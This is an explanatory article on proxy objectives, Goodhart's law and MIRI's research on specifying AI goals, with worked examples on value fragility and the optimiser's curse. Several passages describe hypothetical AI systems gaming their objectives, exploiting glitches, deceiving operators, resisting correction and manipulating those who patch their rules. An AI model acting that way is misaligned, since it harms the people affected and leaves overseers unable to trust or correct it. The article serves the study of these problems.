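# Proxy objectives and human welfare: how optimising a stand-in measure goes wrong, and MIRI's research on specifying objectives

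## Proxies, human welfare and MIRI's research programme

A proxy objective is a measure that stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of schools tracking test scores in place of education and governments tracking GDP in place of welfare. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem in a more severe form. They cannot give a machine "human welfare" as a goal, so they have to write down some other objective or have the machine learn one from data. A machine that optimises this proxy hard enough can destroy the thing it stands for.

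The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, put this problem near the centre of its technical work between 2014 and 2016, and its researchers often illustrated it with a cure for cancer. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the fullest version. In it, a superintelligent system, one smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, must find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming that human. Even this goal is hard to specify, and it does not rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people as test subjects, or building robotic laboratories until they crowd out the biosphere. The requirement not to harm the patient leaves out other people, consent, property and the living world, all of which the people who set the task took for granted. They meant something closer to "cure cancer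 without doing anything bad", and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) observes that such a goal depends on cultural context and shared human knowledge.

### Utility functions and optimisation

U stands for the proxy objective, the measure a system optimises, and V for the true value, which is what the people concerned value and hoped U would capture. The letters follow *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

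Researchers usually write either one as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the idea in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse wants a full cauldron, so he gives the broom a function U that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own function V has those two lines and many more. Soares's half-joking version subtracts 10 if the workshop floods, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and subtracts 1,000,000 if somebody dies.

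An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. For each available action *a* it computes

E[U | *a*] = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

summing over the possible outcomes *o*, and it takes the action with the largest total. Because the broom's U is always 1 or 0, this total is simply the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and that turns a modest chore into an open-ended one. Suppose the broom assigns 99.9% to "the cauldron is full", and another hundred pails would raise the figure to 99.95% while certainly flooding the workshop. Expected U rises by 0.0005, so the broom fetches the pails. Expected V falls by almost 10.

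No real agent can evaluate every action, so in practice the outcome depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the search favours high-scoring options. Comparing more options is one way to increase it. A broom that compares three plans will probably settle on carrying some water, but it is much more likely to find a plan that Mickey never pictured if it compares a billion.

Neth notes that it is controversial whether AI systems are utility maximisers, then sets the question aside. The gap between U and V does not depend on the answer, since it also occurs in hospitals, which are not utility maximisers in any strict sense.

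### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

New Zealand's emergency departments are an unusually well-documented case. In 2009 the government set a target for hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. The six-hour figure was U. According to *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on the episode, the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, and nobody wanted every patient to wait six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) examined lengths of stay at four hospitals from 2007 to 2012 for signs of gaming. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should show exactly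 360. At one large urban hospital the share reached 24% in 2011, a sign that staff were recording stays as finished while patients were still in the department.

Hospitals also moved patients into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards the target. The hospital with the worst record before the target, at 55.5%, reported 97.8% by the end of 2012. That year, 24% of its emergency patients had a very short recorded stay. The researchers attribute this to patients whom family doctors had referred and the hospital sent straight to a short-stay unit. In the researchers' view, these patients should never have counted as emergency presentations.

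The target improved how the hospitals worked, and gaming grew after those improvements, as new short-stay beds gave managers more ways to raise the score. U was therefore a decent guide to V for a while, but it got worse as easy ways of raising U alone became available. The case is a poor model for software in one respect, because the managers knew what the target was for. A search algorithm can go wrong without any intent to game the target. Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's curse" refers to the tendency of any search for high U to pick out cases where U overstates V.

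### Intentions, values and welfare

In the hospital example, the measure differs from what people intend. There is also a gap between what people intend and what is good for them, and closing one gap does not close the other. A machine that carried out its operators' intentions perfectly would still do harm if the operators had misjudged their own interests or cared little for anyone else's. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad similarly distinguish the technical problem of making AI systems act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of which values those should be, and note that the normative problem has received comparatively little attention.

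MIRI's researchers worked mostly on the technical side, so they write about "values", "intentions" and "interests" and seldom about "welfare". Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A footnote adds that more careful wording would refer to the interests of sentient beings, to include animals and any sentient machines. They leave most of the philosophy aside because, they argue, designers will need a way for machines to learn values from people whichever ethical view is correct. Soares also raises, but does not resolve, the worries that operators have poor insight into their own goals and that a system that obeyed only a small group of operators would be an extraordinary moral hazard.

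Neth allows the true utility function V to represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and prudential value is the philosophers' term for what is good for a person. V can therefore stand for human welfare. The warnings about optimising the proxy U still apply in that case, because they depend on U differing from V and hardly at all on what V contains. Successes carry over less easily, because a method that makes U match what people choose, or say they want, captures their welfare only as far as those preferences track it, which makes preference another proxy.

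Several writers think preferences are a poor proxy for human values. Kaj Sotala, a MIRI research associate, argued in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) that the standard concept of preference is insufficient as a definition of human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more radical objection, that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them against each other. If so, V is not a utility function, and writing it as one is an idealisation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for richer representations that can distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences. The field has mostly not taken this up. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that the majority leave "values" undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

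### MIRI's two agendas

Soares described MIRI in his talk as a group working to ensure that people know how to point advanced AI in useful directions by the time it exists. MIRI's website now has a banner opposing the creation of superintelligence, but in the mid-2010s the institute was asking how to make such a system safe, and it set out its answer in two documents.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda of 2014 is the more theoretical. It names three challenges:

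- **Highly reliable agent design.** How can designers build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it, even in situations they never foresaw? This covers how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose actions, how it should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.
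- **Error tolerance.** Designers will make mistakes, so how can they build an agent that helps them find and fix those mistakes? The main topic here is corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by the operators.
- **Value specification.** How can anyone formally specify beneficial goals? The authors think that writing the goals out by hand is implausible even for simple tasks, and they turn instead to value learning, in which the system infers what to pursue from data about people.

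In terms of U and V, reliability means pursuing U competently, value specification means bringing U close to V, and error tolerance means limiting the harm from any difference that remains. Most of the agenda covers reliability. The authors say that it offered the most problems open to immediate work, and they concede that some readers found it more like general AI theory than safety research. They chose problems that were tractable, studied by few others, relevant to alignment in particular, and unsafe to delegate to an AI system later. Error tolerance is their clearest example of the last condition, because a system with an incentive to deceive people should not be trusted to work on preventing deception.

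Two years later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues started from machine learning instead in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The paper opens with the example of a system that drafts plans for curing Parkinson's disease. Its operators would approve of a plan to rent computing power and search efficiently through possible remedies, but would disapprove of one that covered the biosphere in robotic laboratories. The paper organises eight research topics around two obstacles, which are specifying the right objective function and building systems that avoid serious side effects even when the objective function is somewhat wrong. These are value specification and error tolerance from the 2014 agenda. The paper no longer treats reliable agent design as a separate line of research.

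| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data leave a case undecided, and alert its operators? |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system learn to imitate people at complex and difficult tasks? |
| Informed oversight | How can a system act so that a human overseer can assess its work accurately? |
| Generalisable environmental goals | How can designers define a goal over the state of the world and not over sensor readings? |
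| Conservative concepts | How can a classifier learn concepts that exclude highly atypical examples? |
| Impact measures | What penalties lead a system to pursue its goal with few side effects? |
| Mild optimisation | How can a system stop once it has met its goal well enough? |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can designers remove default incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources? |

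Taylor and colleagues do not sort the topics strictly under the two obstacles, and they admit that the line is blurry, because people also value protection from programmers' mistakes. Quantilisers, agents that choose at random among the better options in a trusted set, belong to the topic of mild optimisation. A solution to any of the eight topics must still work when the system becomes far more capable, so a method does not count if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

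### Why testing was not enough

Under both agendas, a system must do more than pass its tests. Soares and Fallenstein rest much of their case on an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, which used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. Such an algorithm improves designs by repeated variation and selection. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant to the simulation's designers. Tests have the same weakness, since people build them from the possibilities they have already thought of.

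Taylor and colleagues argue that proxy objectives become a bigger problem as systems become more capable. If programmers reward a learner for its score in a video game, a weak learner will play the game, but a stronger one may find a glitch that gives enormous scores and exploit that instead. Good behaviour at one level of ability is therefore only weak evidence that a more capable system will also behave well.

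Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a precise statement of the problem a system should solve and an explanation of why the practical system can be expected to solve it. The explanation had to wait until such systems existed, but work on the statement could begin at once. They took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which lays out the tree of all possible moves and works backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but practical chess programs approximate this procedure. Soares said in 2017 that alignment had nothing comparable, and that even with an arbitrarily large computer he could not write a program that would put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

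The comparison with chess suits reliable agent design better than value specification. Chess has an exact definition of checkmate, but nobody has an exact definition of V, and someone who did for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess would still need one. Soares and Fallenstein also grant that technologies have often been applied before the theory behind them was developed. They claim only that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

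### Understanding an intention and acting on it

MIRI's researchers argued that a machine clever enough to cure cancer would know that nobody wanted the kidnappings in the cancer example, but that this knowledge would not change what it did. They drew an analogy with contraception. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because pleasure led to offspring. People now understand this, but they feel no pull to serve natural selection's "purpose" and have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

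Soares's talk explains how this happens. The kind of agent he has in mind has a model of the world and a separate objective, U. What it learns about human language and human wishes goes into the model, where it helps the agent score well on U, but doesn't automatically change U. The agent has a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, since they tend to lower its score, but no such reason to correct an error in U, since U determines the score.

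An obvious weakness of the analogy is that natural selection has no intentions to communicate, whereas human designers do and can try to make "do what we mean" the objective itself. Soares answers that the phrase is informal and nobody knows how to state it precisely in code, and that a system trained towards it may end up with an objective that matches it during training but diverges elsewhere. The contraception case cannot settle whether training would produce such an objective. It does show that a mind can understand the process that shaped its goals without adopting that process's objective, so we cannot assume that intelligence alone would close the gap between U and what people intend.

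## Objectives that leave out something people value

U can differ from V by including something people care about but leaving out other things they care about. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argues that most goals simple enough to write down have this fault, and that a powerful optimiser is likely to sacrifice whatever the goal omits. His main example is a real proposal for giving machines good values.

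### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that engineers train a relatively simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into more complex machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines were doing. Yudkowsky quotes the plan in the blog post *Magical Categories*, noting that it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that Hibbard later wrote a book about it.

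U is then the amount of positive emotion that the recogniser registers. At first the easiest way to raise U may well be to make people happier. Soares argues that a superintelligent machine would find an easier way, mass-producing animatronic figures that mimic happy people just well enough to trigger the recogniser. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

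Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise emotions more accurately than any human and would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He added that he had already moved beyond hard-wired recognition of expressions, and Soares notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. The reply counts against the crudest version of the story, but it leaves a problem with the training data. Nobody can make molecular smiley faces while the recogniser is in training, so the data can't include any labelled as not happy. A recogniser could be right about every face anyone has ever seen and still be wrong about objects that only a superintelligent machine could build.

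### What happens to the variables that U ignores

Soares pictures the possible outcomes as a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience comes from one small region of this space, where the objects are people and about two metres tall. Inside that region, the number of objects is a decent proxy, since more smiling objects means more happy people.

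Hibbard's U counts smiles but has no term for size or moral worth, so the machine gives up both wherever that raises the count. The material in a single two-metre figure would make about eight million figures one centimetre tall. The highest counts would come from the smallest devices that can imitate a smile, and these have little or no moral worth.

Soares uses linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a linear function under linear constraints, to explain why this should be typical. If a farmer with 100 acres earns slightly more per acre from wheat than from barley, the most profitable plan is to grow only wheat, however small the difference. In general, the permitted options form a shape with flat sides, and if the function has a maximum, the function reaches it at one or more corners.

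Soares suggests that "for intuitively similar reasons" the best solution to a goal tends to lie at a corner or edge of what is possible. A commenter on Soares's online announcement of the paper objected that this claim is much weaker than the one before it, which is a theorem, and Soares reworded the passage. The objection is fair, because if the price of wheat falls as the farmer grows more, the best plan may be a mixture of crops.

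Optimising an objective that ignores some variables can produce extreme results even when the objective is not linear. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considered a system optimising a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. This does not always happen, because changing an ignored variable may have no effect on the score. The problem arises when the ignored variable competes for resources with what the score measures, as size competes with count. Something can also be produced in large amounts without anyone trying to maximise it, and a commenter on the post *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide in the modern world.

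The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". The goal given to the machine contains no information about some of the dimensions that matter. Soares stresses that the machine does not misinterpret anything, although Bostrom's term suggests wilful misreading.

### A worked example with two goods

The harm from leaving a good out of the objective depends on how the goods combine. Suppose people have 100 units of resources to split between two goods, *a* and *b*, and start with 50 units in each. A system that maximises the proxy U = *a* then takes over the split and moves resources from *b* to *a* until *b* has none. The table shows how V changes during this shift under two assumptions about what people value.

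| *a* (= U) | *b* | V = √*a* + √*b* | V = √(*ab*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 | 43.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the goods add, people lose all of *b* but get more *a* in return, and V falls by about 29%. If the goods multiply, each is worthless without the other, and V falls to zero. Most of that fall comes late. The first 25 units that the system moves reduce V by less than 7 points, while the last unit alone reduces it by almost 10, so someone who watched only the early stages would have little cause for alarm.

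The multiplicative case fits some familiar measures of welfare. One commenter on Soares's announcement proposed life expectancy as a first approximation of what an AI should maximise, since it is easier to measure than happiness and is higher in societies where people would choose to be born. Another replied that life expectancy is higher in good societies only because good things currently occur together, and that anyone who optimised for it directly could find many ways to make lives longer but less good. If *a* is the length of a life and *b* is how good each year of it is, multiplying them is a more natural way to measure welfare than adding them.

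Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) extends the multiplicative case to many goods. In its toy model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor has an expected value of 0.5, so the expected product is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors that is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The essay compares this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such a person's overall wellbeing may be much closer to a middling life than to the best lives.

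The post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* notes that an objective may be able to leave out values that don't grow with resources if all values simply add, but has to include them if they multiply the values that do grow. Whether real values multiply in this way is an open question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a general theorem about proxies that omit some of what people value.

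### Unforeseen maxima

Hibbard's proposal looks naive now, but the flaw in Soares's second example is harder to spot. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent would show curiosity, creativity and a taste for beauty if its goal was to find new patterns that let it compress the record of its observations. The idea is plausible because human discoveries work somewhat like this. Newton's laws, for instance, replace many separate facts about falling bodies and planets with a few equations.

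Soares points out a much easier way to score. The agent takes regular data, such as a long run of zeros, and builds a device that encrypts it with a secret key. The agent watches the output, which looks random and won't compress until the device reveals the key. The whole record then compresses to a few lines. The agent can repeat this for as long as it has resources, scoring higher than it would through science or art without doing anything a person would call discovery.

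Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen maximums. To check a proposed goal, people think of ways a machine might pursue it and ask whether the results would be good. Schmidhuber's goal passes this check if the plans they think of are research and art. But the machine will carry out the highest-scoring plan available, which may be one that nobody considered. Soares supports the point with Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit, which turned into a radio. The case is evidence that even a simple search can find solutions its designers hadn't considered, but since the radio did no harm, it isn't evidence that such solutions will be bad.

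### Why forbidding bad outcomes is not enough

Each restriction added to the goal of Hibbard's machine would block one way to get a high count of smiles, but the machine would still maximise the count. To stop it from building animatronics, its designers could require that the smiles come from real humans. Soares expects that the machine would then drug people. If the designers also forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

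Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes this in general terms. Suppose *X* is the highest-scoring option and the designers add a penalty *P* to exclude it. The next-best option may well be *X′*, the option most like *X* that does not trigger *P*. Likewise, in the two-good example, if people see that *b* has fallen to zero and add a rule that *b* must be at least 1, the system chooses *a* = 99 and *b* = 1. With V = √(*ab*), the rule restores less than a fifth of the original value.

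Patches don't always fail. According to the article, the problem is foreseeable under three conditions:

- The system searches for whatever meets its criterion, so that anything with the same useful consequences as *X* is also a candidate.
- The domain is too rich for people to list all of *X*'s neighbours. In noughts and crosses a designer can forbid the centre square and know that no other square is secretly equivalent to it. In the real world, a designer who rules out giving people heroin has probably left some other chemical that does much the same thing.
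- The system has no exact definition of what people value in that domain. Chess is rich too, but a chess program knows exactly what counts as winning, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of a good position.

The article describes the same pattern in business, where outlawing a profitable practice often leads to a close variant that is still technically legal. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example from AI, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the game's rules acted as patches, and several times the program found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

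*Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why it is hard to cut the process short with a single instruction, such as "make people happy, but not in any bad way". The word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary, but people don't notice the complication because their minds have already reduced it to a single scale. The same is true of "bad", which covers a much larger set of outcomes. A machine that already had the full concept of "bad" could follow the instruction, but giving it that concept means specifying V, which was the original problem.

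*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether a system could see enough examples of patches to infer the rest, including restrictions as different from the examples as "don't imprison small children". The post leaves the question open and warns that the system might just learn to manipulate whoever supplies the patches. The Arbital article favours limiting the system to a list of approved strategies over letting it use any strategy that nobody has yet forbidden.

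Soares also objects that a system that needs patches, however many it has, is still searching for outcomes that people regard as bad. He thinks it unwise to build such a system, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

### The claim that value is complex and fragile

Yudkowsky combined these points into a two-part thesis. The first part is that human value is complex, meaning that no short principle generates all of it. The Arbital article *Complexity of value* contrasts learning what people value with learning what is true. A system that learns to answer many different problems correctly will probably pick up a general method that works on new ones. If no similarly general principle underlies value, a system can learn to do the right thing in situations A, B and C and still do the wrong thing in D.

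The second part is that value is fragile, so that losing one component can destroy almost all of it. Yudkowsky argued for this in *Value is Fragile*, a blog post of 2009, by describing minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about, spends its existence feeling that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither.
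- A mind that does not value conscious experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one of these omissions would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. In the worked example, V is complex because it depends on many goods, and fragile because some of those goods multiply the rest. He concludes in the conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that a safe system would need to learn human values in detail and that a simple design would not be enough.

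The fragility thesis has less support than its influence might suggest. *Value is Fragile* gives examples and refers readers to about three-quarters of Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts for the full defence. Soares cites the thesis but says that arguing for it is beyond his paper's scope. Forethought's multiplicative model is a more explicit defence, but of a milder claim. Yudkowsky wrote that a future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". Forethought compares each future with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, so a future could lose most of that potential and still be wonderful in absolute terms.

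### Missing parts and small errors

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks that Yudkowsky's examples show the wrong kind of mistake. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that they show value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which implies little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Leaving it out is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory, and leaving out boredom is the same kind of mistake by an adult who tries to write down human values from memory. Grace suspects that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after machine learning had changed the method.

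The two-good example gives this objection some support. Suppose V = √(*ab*), which is the same as *a*^0.5 · *b*^0.5, and a system learns the slightly wrong proxy U = *a*^0.6 · *b*^0.4. It settles on 60 units of *a* and 40 of *b*, and V is 49.0 instead of 50. But if the system makes a different small error and learns U = 0.51*a* + 0.49*b*, it puts everything into *a*, like the farmer with the wheat, and V is zero. Both proxies include both goods and get the weights roughly right, but the second misses the fact that each good is worthless without the other. Grace's comparison with faces is a reason to expect that a system might learn how the goods fit together, since a face generator has to learn how noses relate to eyes as well as that faces have noses.

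Adding something irrelevant to V does less harm than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* considers a system that maximises V + W, where W is an unrelated goal. If W can contribute at most one unit, the system will never give up more than one unit of V for it, so the result is still good if one unit of V matters little. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them, but that the process of specifying them is fragile.

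Grace also asks how close an AI system's values need to be to human values. People differ in their values, and a single person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection, so "human values" covers a range of values. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell within that range need not be worse than one shaped by other people. She grants that limited training data push a system's values away from the intended ones, and that a system that only pretended to share them could have almost any values. But if training avoids such pretence, she thinks the remaining difference could be very small. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she wrote that even a flawed objective may be tolerable if AI systems gain influence gradually, because people could keep correcting them. This depends on whether people can correct the systems faster than the systems'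 influence grows.

### The reply from extreme optimisation

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Grace that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite particular kinds of small difference. He also gives the closest thing he has found to a formal argument that small differences in general are dangerous. Suppose U is similar enough to V that the two are correlated across all the options people normally encounter. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of options, and somewhere in that space the correlation stops holding. If it disappears completely, knowing that an option has the highest possible U gives no information about its V. The best guess is then that the option has the same V as a randomly chosen arrangement of matter, which is close to worthless.

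This reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with faces. A face generator produces images that resemble its training photographs, rather than searching all possible images for the one with the highest "face" score. Such a search could produce a very strange image. One commenter on Grace's earlier post similarly predicted that any maximiser would find and exploit errors in its own model of human morality.

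Forethought's essay describes three main accounts of wellbeing, on which a good life consists of good experiences, of getting what one wants, or of a list of goods that also includes things like knowledge and friendship. At present the accounts support much the same policies, because money, education and health serve all three, but they could diverge in a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds. Such a civilisation might fill the future with beings in constant bliss who have no knowledge, friends or autonomy, which could be close to ideal on the first account but lose almost everything of value on the third. A system trained on one account could not learn from any amount of evidence about ordinary lives that it was heading for a disaster by the standards of another.

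Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation between U and V breaks down. He also worries that it proves too much, since people's values also differ and nothing limits the argument to machines. Some of his friends would be content with the repeated bliss or the experience machines that Yudkowsky counts as the loss of all value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have a great deal in common, yet pursued to the extreme, the first view leads to a universe full of bliss and the second to an empty one. If any small difference in values is ruinous under extreme optimisation, most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to one another.

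Carlsmith doubts that things are that bad, and expects a great many people would do far better with the future than a machine that cared only about paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even under very strong optimisation, and identifying them would help show how accurate a machine's objective has to be.

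## How a search selects for the proxy's errors

Carlsmith's argument relies on the correlation between U and V failing somewhere in a very large space of options. Such failures matter more if a search tends to end up where they occur, and there is a statistical reason to expect that it will. Auctions provide the simplest illustration.

### The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse

Suppose five people bid for an item that is worth $10 to each of them. None knows exactly what it is worth, so each bids $10 plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $2. The highest bid wins, and it usually has a positive error, so the winner pays about $12.33 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse.

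Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone choosing between options has the same problem even without rivals. If an analyst estimates the value of each option without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is, on average, worth less than estimated. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the winning estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

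Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *e* for an option's estimate and *v* for its true value. Let "top" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

*e*(top) − *v*(top) ≥ *e*(top) − *v*(best) ≥ *e*(best) − *v*(best).

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate is higher than the top one. Each estimate is right on average, so the last quantity averages zero, and the winner's overestimate must therefore average zero or more. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normal or independent.

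The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot in value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced that figure to a fault in their simulation.) The curse is also weaker when the errors are positively correlated, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option ranks highest.

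### When the worst options have the noisiest estimates

When all the options are equally good, the analyst is disappointed but hasn't chosen badly. Yudkowsky gives an example in which relying on the estimates does harm. Five options are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

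The highest estimate among the good options averages about 12.3. A bad option beats that if its error is above 32.3, about a third of a standard deviation, which happens 37% of the time. All five bad options fall short about 10% of the time (0.63⁵), so the top estimate belongs to a bad option about 90% of the time. The top estimate averages nearly 100, but the option it belongs to is worth −17 on average.

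A larger search makes things worse. The table shows what happens with different numbers of good and bad options.

| Options of each kind | Chance that a bad option has the top estimate | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 61% | −8.4 |
| 5 | 90% | −17.1 |
| 10 | 99% | −19.7 |

A random pick would average −5 in every row. Choosing the option with the highest estimate beats that with one option of each kind but does worse with two of each, and with ten of each it almost always picks a bad option. Going from one to ten of each raises the highest estimate among the good options only from 10 to about 13, because their errors are small. Among the bad options, whose errors are large, it rises from −20 to about 134.

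This can also happen when a search doesn't compare options one at a time. Machine-learning methods often adjust a solution in small steps, each in whichever direction raises its estimated score. As Yudkowsky points out, this also amounts to selecting from a very large set of possibilities, and the steps will follow an error that raises the score as readily as a real improvement.

### Correcting the estimates

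Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution, a description of how the true values are likely to be spread before anyone has seen the estimates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then pulls each estimate towards the prior average. If the true values and the errors are both roughly normal, the corrected estimate is

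*m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + σ²)] × (estimate − *m*),

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior and σ is the standard deviation of the error.

In Yudkowsky's example, correcting the estimates with a prior solves the problem almost completely. The prior uses the mean and standard deviation of the ten true values, which are −5 and 15. The correction lowers an estimate of 12 for one of the good options to 11.7, and an estimate of 100 for one of the bad options to −2.7. The bad option's original estimate would have to be above 750 for that option to rank first.

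The correction changes the order of the options because their errors differ in size. If every option had the same prior and the same σ, the correction would shrink all the estimates in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged, so the analyst would expect less but make the same choice.

The correction also depends on the analyst having the right prior and the right σ. If the analyst believes that the noisy estimates have a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 100, they still pick a bad option about 88% of the time after the correction. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from, and Yudkowsky expects a wide enough search to find any large flaw in them.

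Some researchers have become less confident that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew an earlier claim that it removes even the simplest form of Goodhart's law. One difficulty is that the usual guarantees assume the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. Another is that a Bayesian system's estimates may be wrong in a regular way that no single hypothesis captures. The discussion below the piece includes the example of a hypothetical system whose options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. The system could learn from its record to mark such options down, but the record would help little with extreme values it had rarely met. *AISC team report*, a write-up of a project on limiting optimisation, concludes that an ideal set of beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge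 allowed, but that the prior is hard to specify and the updating is computationally intractable.

### From noisy estimates to a faulty objective

In the optimiser's curse, someone knows what they want but can only estimate how much of it each option will provide. Goodhart's curse applies the same reasoning to errors in the objective itself. A machine might compute U exactly for every option, but U could still differ from V because people specified U badly or the machine learned it from limited data. The difference U − V then corresponds to the estimation error. A search for high U favours options with high V, but also options where U − V is large.

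Options unlike anything in the training data may resemble the five bad options in Yudkowsky's example, because nobody has checked U against V for such options and the errors could be very large. A more powerful machine can reach more of them, so Yudkowsky expects small mistakes in an objective to become serious under strong optimisation.

Designers could try to fix this by having the machine treat U as an uncertain estimate of V, but Yudkowsky warns that a search would also exploit any mistake in how they defined that uncertainty.

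### When maximising U still helps

The argument so far shows that U will tend to overstate V for the winning option. It doesn't show that V will be low, and Yudkowsky concedes a simple case in which it won't be. Suppose that U = V + X, where V and the error X are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with a high U probably has a high V and a high X, and by symmetry each accounts for half of the total on average:

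E[V | U] = U/2.

The best of a million such options by U has a U of about 6.9 and a V of about 3.4. Goodhart's curse has made U twice as high as V. But a random option has an average V of 0, and even someone who could see V directly would only find an option with a V of about 4.9. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI used the same example in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017) and noted that someone who can't observe V can do no better than choose the highest U.

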